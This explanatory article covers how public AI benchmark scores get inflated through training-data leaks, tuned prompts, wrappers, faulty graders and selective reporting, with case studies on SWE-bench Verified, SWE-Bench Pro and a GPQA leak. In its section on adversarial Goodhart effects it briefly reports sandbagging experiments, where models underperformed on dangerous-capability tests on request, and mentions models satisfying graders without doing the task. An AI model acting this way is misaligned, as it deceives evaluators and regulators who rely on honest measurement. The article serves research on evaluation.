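# Gaming of public AI benchmarks through leaked tests, tuned prompts, wrappers and selective reporting

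## What a benchmark score is and why pressure distorts it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare AI systems. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, public leaderboards rank models by their scores, and the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several articles. Gaming a benchmark means raising the score without a matching rise in the ability it is meant to measure. A developer may do this deliberately, but the same distortion can also happen unintentionally, for example when a company collects web pages as training data and one of them contains the test.

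### From one question to a published number

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests language models on 80 programming problems in five deliberately awkward programming languages. One of these languages, Befunge-98, arranges its instructions on a two-dimensional grid. One of the easy problems is to add two integers. This problem is an item, meaning a single question or task in a benchmark. It consists of a description in plain English and six test cases, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should produce.

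A piece of software called the wrapper (also known as a harness or scaffold) turns the item into a prompt for the model. The prompt contains the problem description, the documentation for Befunge-98, and an instruction to act as an expert programmer and return only code. It leaves out the six test cases. The wrapper sends the prompt with web access disabled, randomness turned down and the reply capped at 32,000 tokens (fragments of words). The model returns a program, which goes to the grader, the program, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as correct. Here the grader is an interpreter that runs the submission on all six inputs and compares each output with the expected one, byte for byte. A problem counts as solved only if all six outputs match. Sharma and Chopra divide the number of solved problems by 80, so each problem is worth 1.25 percentage points. A leaderboard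 would rank the models by the result.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its "xhigh" setting, solved two of the 80 problems in Befunge-98, or 2.5%, when the prompt contained no solved examples. With three solved examples in the prompt, it solved seven. When the wrapper ran each program, showed the model the actual output next to the expected output and allowed up to five rounds, it solved nine, or 11.2%. In Python and JavaScript, the top models solved all 80. The paper's headline range for the unfamiliar languages is 0–11%. Sharma and Chopra state openly that the upper end is the best result across five models and five ways of prompting.

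A benchmark score applies to a specific combination of model, prompt, wrapper, grader and test items. The usual definition of a benchmark leaves out the prompt and wrapper. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies by the European Commission's research centre, defines a benchmark as test data and performance metrics that a research community adopts as a shared basis for comparison. The same review warns that small differences in prompts and formatting can change results significantly. Whoever runs the test can often choose the prompt and wrapper freely.

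### Who gains from a higher number

Developers gain most obviously from high scores. Eriksson and colleagues describe scores as part of corporate marketing, used to attract customers and investors and to show a model beating its competitors. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Esposito and Zhang (2026) observe in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a company's description of its model as state of the art "is almost always a benchmark claim", and the score behind it goes into press releases, regulatory filings and public rankings. Academic researchers face a milder form of the same pressure, since a paper with a record score is easier to publish than a careful account of a model's failures.

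Buyers want an accurate score and have no obvious use for a high one in itself. But a ranking is easy to act on, and many people will "simply pick the model at the top of the list", in the words of an earlier review quoted by Eriksson and colleagues. A purchasing manager can defend that choice more easily than one based on a private trial. Investors want the truth about a model before they put money in, but afterwards a flattering score helps them too.

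Regulators want measurements they can compare across companies. Under the AI Act, benchmarks help show that high-risk systems meet accuracy and robustness requirements, and help decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk. In the second case, a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities may bring the developer extra obligations, which gives it a reason to prefer a low score. Deliberately underperforming in this way is called sandbagging.

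### Goodhart's law

The idea that such pressure spoils a measure comes from monetary policy. In 1970, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, found a fairly stable statistical relationship between how much money people wanted to hold and variables such as interest rates. The Bank used the finding as one reason to drop direct limits on bank lending, since interest rates alone would keep the money supply in check if the relationship held. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that it broke down within a couple of years. Broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes the breakdown in large part to the new rules, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much better interest rates.

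Goodhart was intrigued by a pattern across countries. Several definitions of money were in use, and the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain, the relationship for a narrower measure of money remained stable over the same years. In what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a 1975 conference paper, Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

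The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about public statistics at about the same time, and may have reached it first. The more a society bases its decisions on a quantitative indicator, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more the indicator will distort the process it was meant to monitor. One of his examples, a schools experiment in Texarkana, resembles the gaming of AI benchmarks. Private contractors were paid according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and they taught the children the answers to specific items on the final test.

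The version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a comment on the audit of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry on open scholarship, connects the sentence with examination performance. Writers on AI, including Sharma and Chopra, regularly credit it to Goodhart. Goodhart's own statement concerns a statistical relationship that someone tries to use for control. Campbell adds that the activity itself suffers, and Strathern shares this concern, describing audit as something that "jeopardizes the life it audits". Applied to AI, Campbell's version implies that scores will become unreliable and that development work will drift towards whatever the tests reward.

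### Four ways a proxy fails

None of these formulations explains the mechanism. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. They use G for the goal, which nobody can observe directly, and M for the measurable proxy that people use in its place. For a benchmark, G is ability and M is the score. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between G and M to collapse.

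*Regressional* Goodhart needs nothing more than noise. If M = G + noise, then choosing the highest M selects partly for ability and partly for good luck. Take ten models that each have an even chance of solving any item on an 80-item benchmark. They are equally able, yet the best of the ten will on average score about 59%, and whoever reads only the top line of the leaderboard will see a winner. The remedy is to shrink the winner's score towards the group average:

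expected ability = average + [variance of ability ÷ (variance of ability + variance of noise)] × (score − average)

With ten equal models the fraction is zero, and the best estimate for the winner is 50%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to beat because Bayesian statistics can correct for it, though doing so requires knowing how large the noise is. The effect also depends on how the errors are distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), it is very weak when errors are normally distributed. But if very large errors are common enough, with a thicker power-law tail than ability has, score and ability become negatively correlated among the top scores. Leaked tests could plausibly produce such errors, since most models might gain little from them while a few gain a great deal.

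*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the score into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. A benchmark has such a limit if its answer key contains mistakes, which Eriksson and colleagues list as a known fault. Faulty items contributed to the retirement of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Suppose that 3 answers in a key of 100 are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 97. A model that scores 99 must have reproduced at least two of the mistakes, through luck, a shared misconception or exposure to the key. A higher score is therefore some evidence of greater ability only up to 97, and any points beyond that come from something else. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between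 interpolation and extrapolation. The extremal variant is harder to predict because scores in the ordinary range show no sign that the relationship will break.

In the *causal* variant, somebody acts on the score, or on something that feeds into it, instead of only observing it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking. Marks rise on two tests whose results used to move together, and a good mark on one now predicts the other less well. Similarly, Eriksson and colleagues report evidence of language models optimised for answering multiple-choice questions. Practice in that format could raise a model's mark on a medical exam without improving its knowledge of medicine. Automated graders can create a similar problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the hypothetical case of a model trained to rate answers. If longer answers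 tend to be better because they contain more information, the rating model may learn to reward length, and selecting for high ratings will then produce longer answers of the same quality.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The clearest example among benchmarks is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. In a 2024 experiment that Eriksson and colleagues review, researchers prompted models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their performance on harmless ones, and the models did so. This shows that a developer could hide a capability this way, but it is not evidence that any developer has done so. The model under test can also be the adversary,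 if it finds a way to satisfy the grader without doing the task.

Real cases usually mix the variants of Goodhart's law. Goodhart's original case was causal or adversarial, since banks changed their behaviour under new rules, and noise had little to do with it. The difference matters to leaderboard readers because enough repeated runs allow a statistical correction for noise but do not remove errors caused by the developer's own choices.

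### The parts of a reported score

Esposito and Zhang turn this into an equation. In their model a score equals the system's true quality, plus a systematic bias, plus random noise divided by the benchmark's validity. Validity falls as models master the easy items and as developers become familiar with the rest, so an ageing benchmark gives noisier readings even if nobody cheats. Their bias term lumps together leaked items, strategic optimisation and quirks of the test. For judging a particular score it is more useful to split that term up:

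**reported score = ability on this kind of task + leakage + fit of prompt + help from wrapper + grader error + luck of selection**

| Term | What it covers | A comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Gains from contamination, the presence of test items, answers or close copies in the training data | The public test against an equally hard fresh test, newer than the training data |
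| Fit of prompt | Wording, examples and answer format that suit this test | The tuned prompt against a plain one, with the same model |
| Help from wrapper | Tools, memory, feedback and retries | The same model with and without them |
| Grader error | Wrong answers that the grader accepts, less right answers that it rejects | The grader's verdicts against a careful expert's |
| Luck of selection | The gain from publishing the best of several results | The published figure against the average of all runs |

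The ability term is whatever remains, which is the average score the model would get on fresh items with a plain prompt, no help and a faultless grader. The equation is therefore true by definition. It is useful because anyone applying it has to ask which term a given improvement belongs to. Any term except ability can be negative. For example, a clumsy prompt lowers the score, and so does a grader that rejects correct answers for a stray space.

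The qualifier "on this kind of task" matters. A model that solves 80 out of 80 problems in Python can solve such problems in Python, even though it fails in Befunge-98, but its Python score doesn't measure programming ability in general. Training aimed at a benchmark can also raise the ability term, but perhaps only for tasks similar to those in the test.

The terms can also interact rather than simply add. In Sharma and Chopra's results, when the prompt included three solved examples, GPT-5.4 solved five more problems in Befunge-98, the same number in Whitespace (a language written entirely in spaces, tabs and line breaks), and one fewer in Shakespeare, whose programs read like plays. These counts are small, so some of the difference may be chance. In Python, the examples could not raise the scores of models already at 100%. How much a prompt helps therefore depends on what the model can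 already do and how far its score is below the maximum.

Retries and grader error multiply each other in a similar way. If a grader wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, a wrapper that submits ten different bad answers and keeps any that passes will get at least one through about 40% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. The increase from 5% to 40% could be attributed partly to the wrapper and partly to the grader, and no split is uniquely right. The same is true of the gain when a wrapper with web access finds the test answers online. Sharma and Chopra publish their test cases, but they ran the models with web access switched off, so this could not happen in their tests.

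### Eliciting, fitting and deceiving

Arguments about gaming often confuse eliciting, fitting and deceiving. Eliciting means bringing out an ability the model already has, for example by giving it the documentation for Befunge-98, or by telling it to return only code when a comment would crash the interpreter. Fitting means adapting the model or the set-up to features of one test, so that the gain disappears on other tasks of the same kind. Deceiving means misleading the reader about what was measured or how.

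In principle, researchers can tell eliciting from fitting by running the old and new set-ups on fresh items and checking whether the gain survives. Fitting can happen without any intent to mislead, as in a case that Eriksson and colleagues recount. An image classifier detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but it had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition, because most of the positive images contained one. Performance dropped by over 20% once researchers removed those images.

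Deceiving depends on what the developer discloses, so it can accompany either of the others. For example, the nine problems that GPT-5.4 solved with interpreter feedback and up to five rounds are a fair report of what the model does with help, if the figure is published with that description. The same figure would mislead if it were presented as the model's plain score next to a rival's result from a single attempt, even though every run was genuine. Likewise, reporting the best score from 25 combinations of model and prompt is misleading only if the score isn't labeled "best of 25". Fitting, however, makes a score too high even when the developer openly says that it tuned its prompt on the test items.

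Readers often lack the information they need to judge a benchmark score. One analysis that Eriksson and colleagues cite examined 24 leading language-model benchmarks and found that only four came with scripts for replicating the results, and no more than ten reported repeated runs or statistical significance.

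## How test questions and answers leak into training, and what that does to scores

Test material can leak into a language model's training at any stage. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on smaller collections of questions with good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for success. Most developers publish neither kind of data, so much of what outsiders know about leaks comes from the few models with open training data and from experiments in which researchers planted test items.

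### Routes into the training data

The simplest way for a benchmark to leak is through web scraping. Researchers put benchmarks online so that others can run them, and web crawlers collect the files along with everything else. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) notes that many developers have found overlap between benchmarks and their own training data. Meta, for example, estimated that this overlap might have added up to 8 points to Llama 3's score on PiQA and up to 14 on HellaSwag, two tests of everyday common sense. Test items can also leak during evaluation. Evaluators often submit them through a company's online interface, and *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) points out that the company may store them and train later models on them.

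A model can learn about a test's answers from its training data even if its developer removed every copy of the test. Many coding tests use real bugs from open-source projects, where the corrected code, the discussion of the bug and the release notes were public before anyone built the benchmark. Training on this material gives a model some information about the answers.

Developers usually look for copies by searching for runs of words that a document shares with a test item, but this misses paraphrases and translations. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for paraphrases in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They converted 1% of the pretraining data, and all the fine-tuning data for one version of the model, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. A language model then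 judged a selection of the closest matches to each test. For 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, they found at least one text with equivalent content. Some of these may not be leaks in the ordinary sense, since programmers often write similar exercises independently. The rate also varies widely between tests, and they found no equivalents for MuSR, whose murder mysteries come from an automatic generator.

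Test items can also leak into training through synthetic data. Many benchmarks have a training split, which is a set of practice items, and a separate test split used for scoring. Developers sometimes have a language model rewrite the practice items to produce more training material. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, did this with 25 benchmarks, and they mention comparable material in Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. The practice is legitimate as long as the test split is kept out, but in their case test items got in.

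Fine-tuning data can also contain test questions and their answers. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles that the developers of Olmo 3 list among the tests they use to evaluate the model. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles, with solutions, in the model's reinforcement-learning data. Among puzzles with a grid of four by four or larger, the share was at least 70%.

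Finally, a developer could include a test on purpose. Intent is hard to establish from the data, because a deliberate leak can look identical to a careless one, and it raises the score by the same amount. (A model with web access may also look up answers during the test itself, but that is a separate problem from leaked training data.)

### The arithmetic of a leak

If a share c of the items has leaked, the expected score is

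**S = (1 − c)a + cm**

where a is the model's accuracy on unseen items and m is its accuracy on leaked ones. Take a model with a = 60% and m = 95%, on a test where 20% of the items have leaked. Its score is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95 = 67%.

The inflation, S − a, equals c(m − a), or 0.2 × 35 = 7 points here, enough to lift the model above a rival with clean training data and a true accuracy of 65%. A model that already gets 90% of unseen items right would gain only one point from the same leak, so a leak that reaches every model narrows the score gap between weak and strong models.

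In practice m, the model's accuracy on leaked items, is hard to know, but results on ZebraLogic suggest it can be far below 100%. Olmo 3 scored 28.4% before the reinforcement learning that included the leaked puzzles, and 32.9% after it. Spiesberger and colleagues think the leak probably caused the rise. They may be right, although the previous stage of training, whose data contained no copies of the puzzles, had added more than 10 points. Because half of the puzzles were leaked, m − a would be only about 9 points even if the leak accounted for the whole 4.5-point rise, which would put m near 37%.

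The formula also assumes that leaked and unseen items are equally hard, and that leaking some items doesn't change performance on the others. The second assumption fails in experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, who fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or paraphrases of half of a benchmark's items. On some benchmarks, accuracy rose by about 20% on both the half used for training and the unseen half, and paraphrases raised accuracy as much as exact copies did. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve. When the researchers mixed paraphrases into other training data at roughly the rate they had found in real training data, performance still rose by around 15%.

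The model in these experiments got better at one test without getting much better at the wider skill. Comparing leaked and unleaked items within the same benchmark would therefore understate how much the leak inflated the score. A separate test of the same skill gives a safer estimate.

### How the gain depends on size, repetition and later training

Early estimates of how much leakage raises scores compared test items that were in the training data with items that were not. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes one by Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), who studied HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. They found a performance gap of 32% to 62.5% between the problems most similar to the models' pretraining data and those least similar. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of leakage, because a problem with many near-copies online is probably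 also more conventional, and so easier. To separate the two effects, researchers have to plant test items in the training data themselves.

Bordt and colleagues trained models from scratch on web pages and inserted questions from seven benchmarks at random points. They inserted some questions 4 times, some 12 times and some 144 times, and kept 10,000 others out for comparison. The table gives the accuracy for four sizes of model, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended by a 2022 study known as Chinchilla.

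| Parameters | Questions kept out | Inserted 4 times | Inserted 12 times | Inserted 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Including four copies of each test question among billions of training tokens raised the smallest model's accuracy by about 6 points and the largest model's by nearly 16. With 144 copies, even the smallest model answered almost every question correctly.

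By current standards, however, these models were trained on very little data. When Bordt and colleagues trained the smallest model on twice the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies gave an advantage of 18 points. At 15 times that amount, they could no longer detect an advantage. This happens because later updates on new text gradually erase the effect of earlier ones, a process called forgetting. In another run, they inserted all the questions early and then trained on clean text for five more Chinchilla amounts, and even the benefit of 144 copies disappeared. They also gave a larger model, a partly trained OLMo-7B, four exposures to several benchmarks. Its accuracy on them rose by 17 points on average, but it lost 87% of that gain after 13% of its remaining training, leaving about 2 points.

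A replication in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found substantial, though less complete, forgetting. The effect of 144 repetitions was still statistically significant after the same five Chinchilla amounts of further training. The effect of the smallest number of repetitions was also significant, but the effects of the numbers in between were not, probably because the groups of questions differed in some other way.

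In these experiments the model only had to prefer one short answer over others. Many current tests ask for a full written solution, which is harder to recite. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on data containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Accuracy stayed near that of an uncontaminated model with ten copies or fewer, then jumped to its maximum at around 100. A single copy made the models much better at predicting the text of the solutions, but not good enough to write one out correctly.

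These models had memorised the text of the solutions. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to roughly zero at every level of contamination they tested. Most systems pick each token with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. Raising it from 0 to 1 also disrupted recitation, cutting accuracy by a factor of about two in lightly contaminated models and up to 40 in heavily contaminated ones. One unlucky token can divert a model from a memorised solution, and this is more likely to happen in a long solution.

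Further training on fresh text weakened the effect of the leak, as in the experiments on forgetting. Fine-tuning on MATH's official practice problems made models trained on few copies of the test better at predicting its solutions, but made models trained on many copies worse. The heavily contaminated models did learn something general from the practice problems, but they lost more by forgetting what they had memorised.

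Models this small cannot do competition mathematics, so a leak could give them only text to recite. Larger models seem able to apply leaked information more flexibly. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) tested Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B (7 and 31 billion parameters) on 2,048 tasks that no model could have seen before or worked out. Each task describes a database query or Python program with one value missing, and gives an arbitrary key and four possible values. A private register links each key to its correct value. Before testing any model, Singh ran every program with all four values to confirm that only the correct one passed all the hidden checks.

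For each model and each of the two programming languages, Singh then trained two adapters, small add-on modules that change a model's behaviour. One was trained on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Every task therefore had its own control, so task difficulty could not explain any improvement with the adapter trained on the answer.

Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing among four values. Exposure raised scores by between 3.2 points (Mistral on database queries) and 10.7 points (Gemma on database queries), and by 6.3 points on average. The average gain was almost the same when the tasks were paraphrased, and about 4 points when Singh also renamed the tables or data fields. The gain persisted after rewording, unlike in the MATH experiments, perhaps because a model can apply a single fact to a reworded task more easily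 than a page of working.

The 6.3-point gain shouldn't be used as a general correction for contaminated scores. Singh repeated each answer 64 times in fine-tuning, which is not how a test normally leaks through the web, and allowed only four responses. The adapters also ran at a scale of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, and other settings might have given a different gain.

For a current model, the timing of a leak and the amount of training after it probably matter at least as much as the number of copies. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount of data, so a handful of copies early in pretraining may have had little lasting effect. Copies in fine-tuning data arrive near the end, when there is less training left to make the model forget them. The forgetting results may not extend to larger models, though, because the experiments stop at 7 billion parameters,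 and Bordt and colleagues found that larger models gain more from the same leak when the amount of training data is fixed.

### The rephrased GPQA questions

Soofi S is a German-English model with about 30 billion parameters, built by a German consortium with government funding. In the later part of pretraining, Droste and colleagues trained it for ten passes over a small dataset called QA-base, which was meant to contain the paraphrased practice items from the 25 benchmarks in both languages. They published the training data, which allowed outside readers to discover shortly after the release that QA-base also contained rephrased questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, including its widely used Diamond subset.

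QA-base included the entire GPQA test because of a misleading label. GPQA has no practice items, and all of its questions sit in a single split on the hosting site Hugging Face, labelled "train" by default. The program that assembled QA-base selected splits by name, so it collected the test questions as training material.

In a revised report in July 2026, Droste and colleagues confirmed the leak and described the label as "an explanation of the failure mode, not as an excuse". They removed the GPQA results, recalculated the averages for every model in their comparison, withdrew a group of held-out tests that had included GPQA, and released a corrected dataset. A wider check found the same mistake with TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks, three benchmarks for which they had reported no scores.

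The training records show a gradual rise in the GPQA Diamond score during this phase, from 32.3% to 43.4%, which nobody on the team had noticed as a sign of a leak because other scores were climbing too. The model gained 9.0 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 18.3 points on HumanEval. Droste and colleagues conclude that a diluted leak of this kind slowly inflates scores in a way that looks just like real progress.

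Nobody trained the same model without the GPQA questions, so it is unknown how much of the 11.1 points came from the leak. The final score does limit how much the model could have memorised. If the whole test leaked, c is 100% and S equals m, so the model got only 43.4% of leaked questions right after ten passes. QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data in this phase and contained the questions as paraphrases, so this result fits the finding that models fall well short of complete recall when leaked questions are a small share of the training data.

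The team now searches its training data for runs of words shared with its tests, but this remedy looks weaker than the others because paraphrases like those in QA-base can easily escape the search. To address the actual mistake, the team also now keeps a list of permitted splits for every benchmark, based on the benchmark's original publication.

The leak mattered mainly for comparing models of this class. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. A complete leak could add at most 5 points to the score of a model that already answers 95% of the questions correctly.

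### SWE-bench Verified: hidden tests and remembered fixes

Leaked knowledge did more damage on SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of AI coding ability, because the grading was also faulty. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) with the code change that resolved it. The model receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch.

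The grader then runs two sets of tests hidden from the model. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass if the patch solves the problem. Tests in the second set already pass on the old code and should still pass after the patch, which checks that it has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Programmers wrote many of these tests to check one particular fix, and other correct fixes can fail them. To remove unfair tasks, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The company abandoned the benchmark eighteen months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they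 found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that were too narrow because they required an implementation detail the task never mentions. In one task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a patch that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails immediately. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, checking behaviour outside the task. One task from sympy, a mathematics library, describes a single problem with a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three problems. A further 5.1% had other faults.

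The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* overstated the finding by applying the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. The figure represents 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If those 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that let bad patches through, because OpenAI selected tasks that its own model tended to fail.

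Some models solved the faulty tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth up to 6.2 points on the benchmark. One of them concerns Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the task text does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had "maybe added" such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and the release notes for version 4.1 describe it. An equally skilled programmer who didn't know about later versions of Django could have written a working fix and still failed the tests.

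On tasks like this, accuracy without leaked knowledge is close to zero, so the gain m − a can be nearly as large as m. A leak can therefore raise scores most where the tests are faulty. The memory of Django's release notes is real knowledge that might help someone working on Django, but it would be useless on a company's private code.

To find out how widespread this memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had the task description, the human fix and the tests. Over 15 turns, it could change its questions, its instructions and the opening words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task the questioning drew out, and for the strongest cases a second check made sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

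All three models had memorized at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 was given part of one sentence from a task description and reproduced the fix, including the exact condition added to the code. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function for a different task and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task about usernames and the corrected pattern for checking them.

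These examples are convincing evidence of leakage, but c can't be calculated from them because OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. OpenAI also reports that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but gives no figure. It stopped publishing its own scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the second retraction

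SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, some of them from private code, and grades patches in much the same way. When OpenAI ran its memory probe on it, it found fewer and milder traces of leakage, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. But according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

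That report, which Ganhotra dates to July 2026, describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed those in two ways. In the first review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code and the models' attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the second, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it. The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

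A score of 80.3% is hard to explain if 30% of the tasks are broken. Solving every sound task would earn a model only 70%, so the other 10.3 points would have to come from broken tasks, and more if the model failed any sound ones.

Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests have low coverage, meaning they check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. The audit's other three categories of fault make a task harder: tests that are too strict about implementation details, prompts that leave out requirements the tests enforce, and prompts that suggest the wrong behaviour. A model can pass those tasks only by guessing or remembering what the tests require. The table shows how much each kind of fault must have contributed to a score of 80.3%.

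| | Agents and a researcher | Software engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Sound tasks | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Minimum from broken tasks | 7.7 points | 14.4 points |
| Tasks with low coverage as the main fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Minimum from the other faults | 3.6 points | 5.0 points |

On either count, lenient tests alone cannot explain the score. At least 3.6 to 5 points seem to come from tasks where the model met a requirement that the prompt left out or contradicted. These minimums are approximate. Low test coverage may be more common than the table suggests, because the engineers often found several faults in the same task, and some tasks they called broken may only have been difficult. Still, models that had memorized the original fixes would produce this pattern.

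Developers have acknowledged some memorisation in footnotes to two 2026 model launches, which Ganhotra quotes. OpenAI marked GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score with an asterisk, explaining that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 4.7 that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version. Both companies still published the scores. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should include an account of its audits, its leakage checks and the results on any cleaner subset.

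The retirement of SWE-bench Verified raised suspicions about OpenAI's motives. A contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially open-source ones, and The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have had a strategic reason to drop it. OpenAI does compete on these rankings, and it audited the tasks on which its own model had lost points. But it also included GPT-5.2 among its examples of contamination, and later disowned a test it had promoted. Anyone can check the pylint and sympy examples in public code, but the overall percentages are harder to verify because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI has not released its verdicts on individual tasks. With those verdicts, outsiders could recalculate every developer's score on the sound tasks alone and see whose ranking the faulty tasks had helped.

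## How leaked test material is detected, and how far detection can be trusted

Developers can search their own training data for leaked benchmark questions. Outsiders rarely have that data, so they look for traces in the model, such as the probabilities it gives to test questions or its ability to recite them. They can also write new questions and see whether the model scores lower on them. All of these methods miss some leaks and raise some false alarms.

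### Searching for copies

The usual method computes the share of a test item's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also appear in a training document, and counts the item as leaked if that share exceeds some threshold. It misses paraphrases and can also flag items that haven't leaked. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages. Any training set that includes Wikipedia will overlap with SQuAD, even if it contains none of the questions.

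A tester who can't see a model's training data can search the web for the test questions. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched for 513 MMLU questions. They flagged the 13.8% for which the results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This shows that many MMLU questions are easy to find online, but not that a particular model trained on them. The paper also estimates that contamination adds about 4 points to MMLU accuracy, but it calculates that figure by multiplying accuracy, the flagged share and a fixed factor of 0.4 rather than measuring the effect.

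Benchmark creators can make leaks easier to find by putting a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can then remove any document containing the string from their training data, and outsiders can check whether a model can reproduce it. A model that reproduces the string has almost certainly trained on a document containing it, though that document might be a page about the benchmark and not the test itself. The string is easily lost, for instance when someone pastes a single question into a forum, so a model that can't reproduce it may still have seen test questions.

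### Likelihood tests

A language model gives every token a probability based on the text before it, and training on a text raises the probabilities of its tokens. The simplest likelihood test therefore averages the log-probabilities of a test item's tokens and treats a high average as a sign of exposure. Min-K% averages only the k% least probable tokens, on the reasoning that an unfamiliar passage usually contains a few very improbable tokens, while a memorised one contains hardly any.

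Both tests need access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. They also don't separate text the model has seen from text that is easy to predict, since a conventional question gets a high probability either way. Typical values differ between models, so a threshold that works for one may fail for another.

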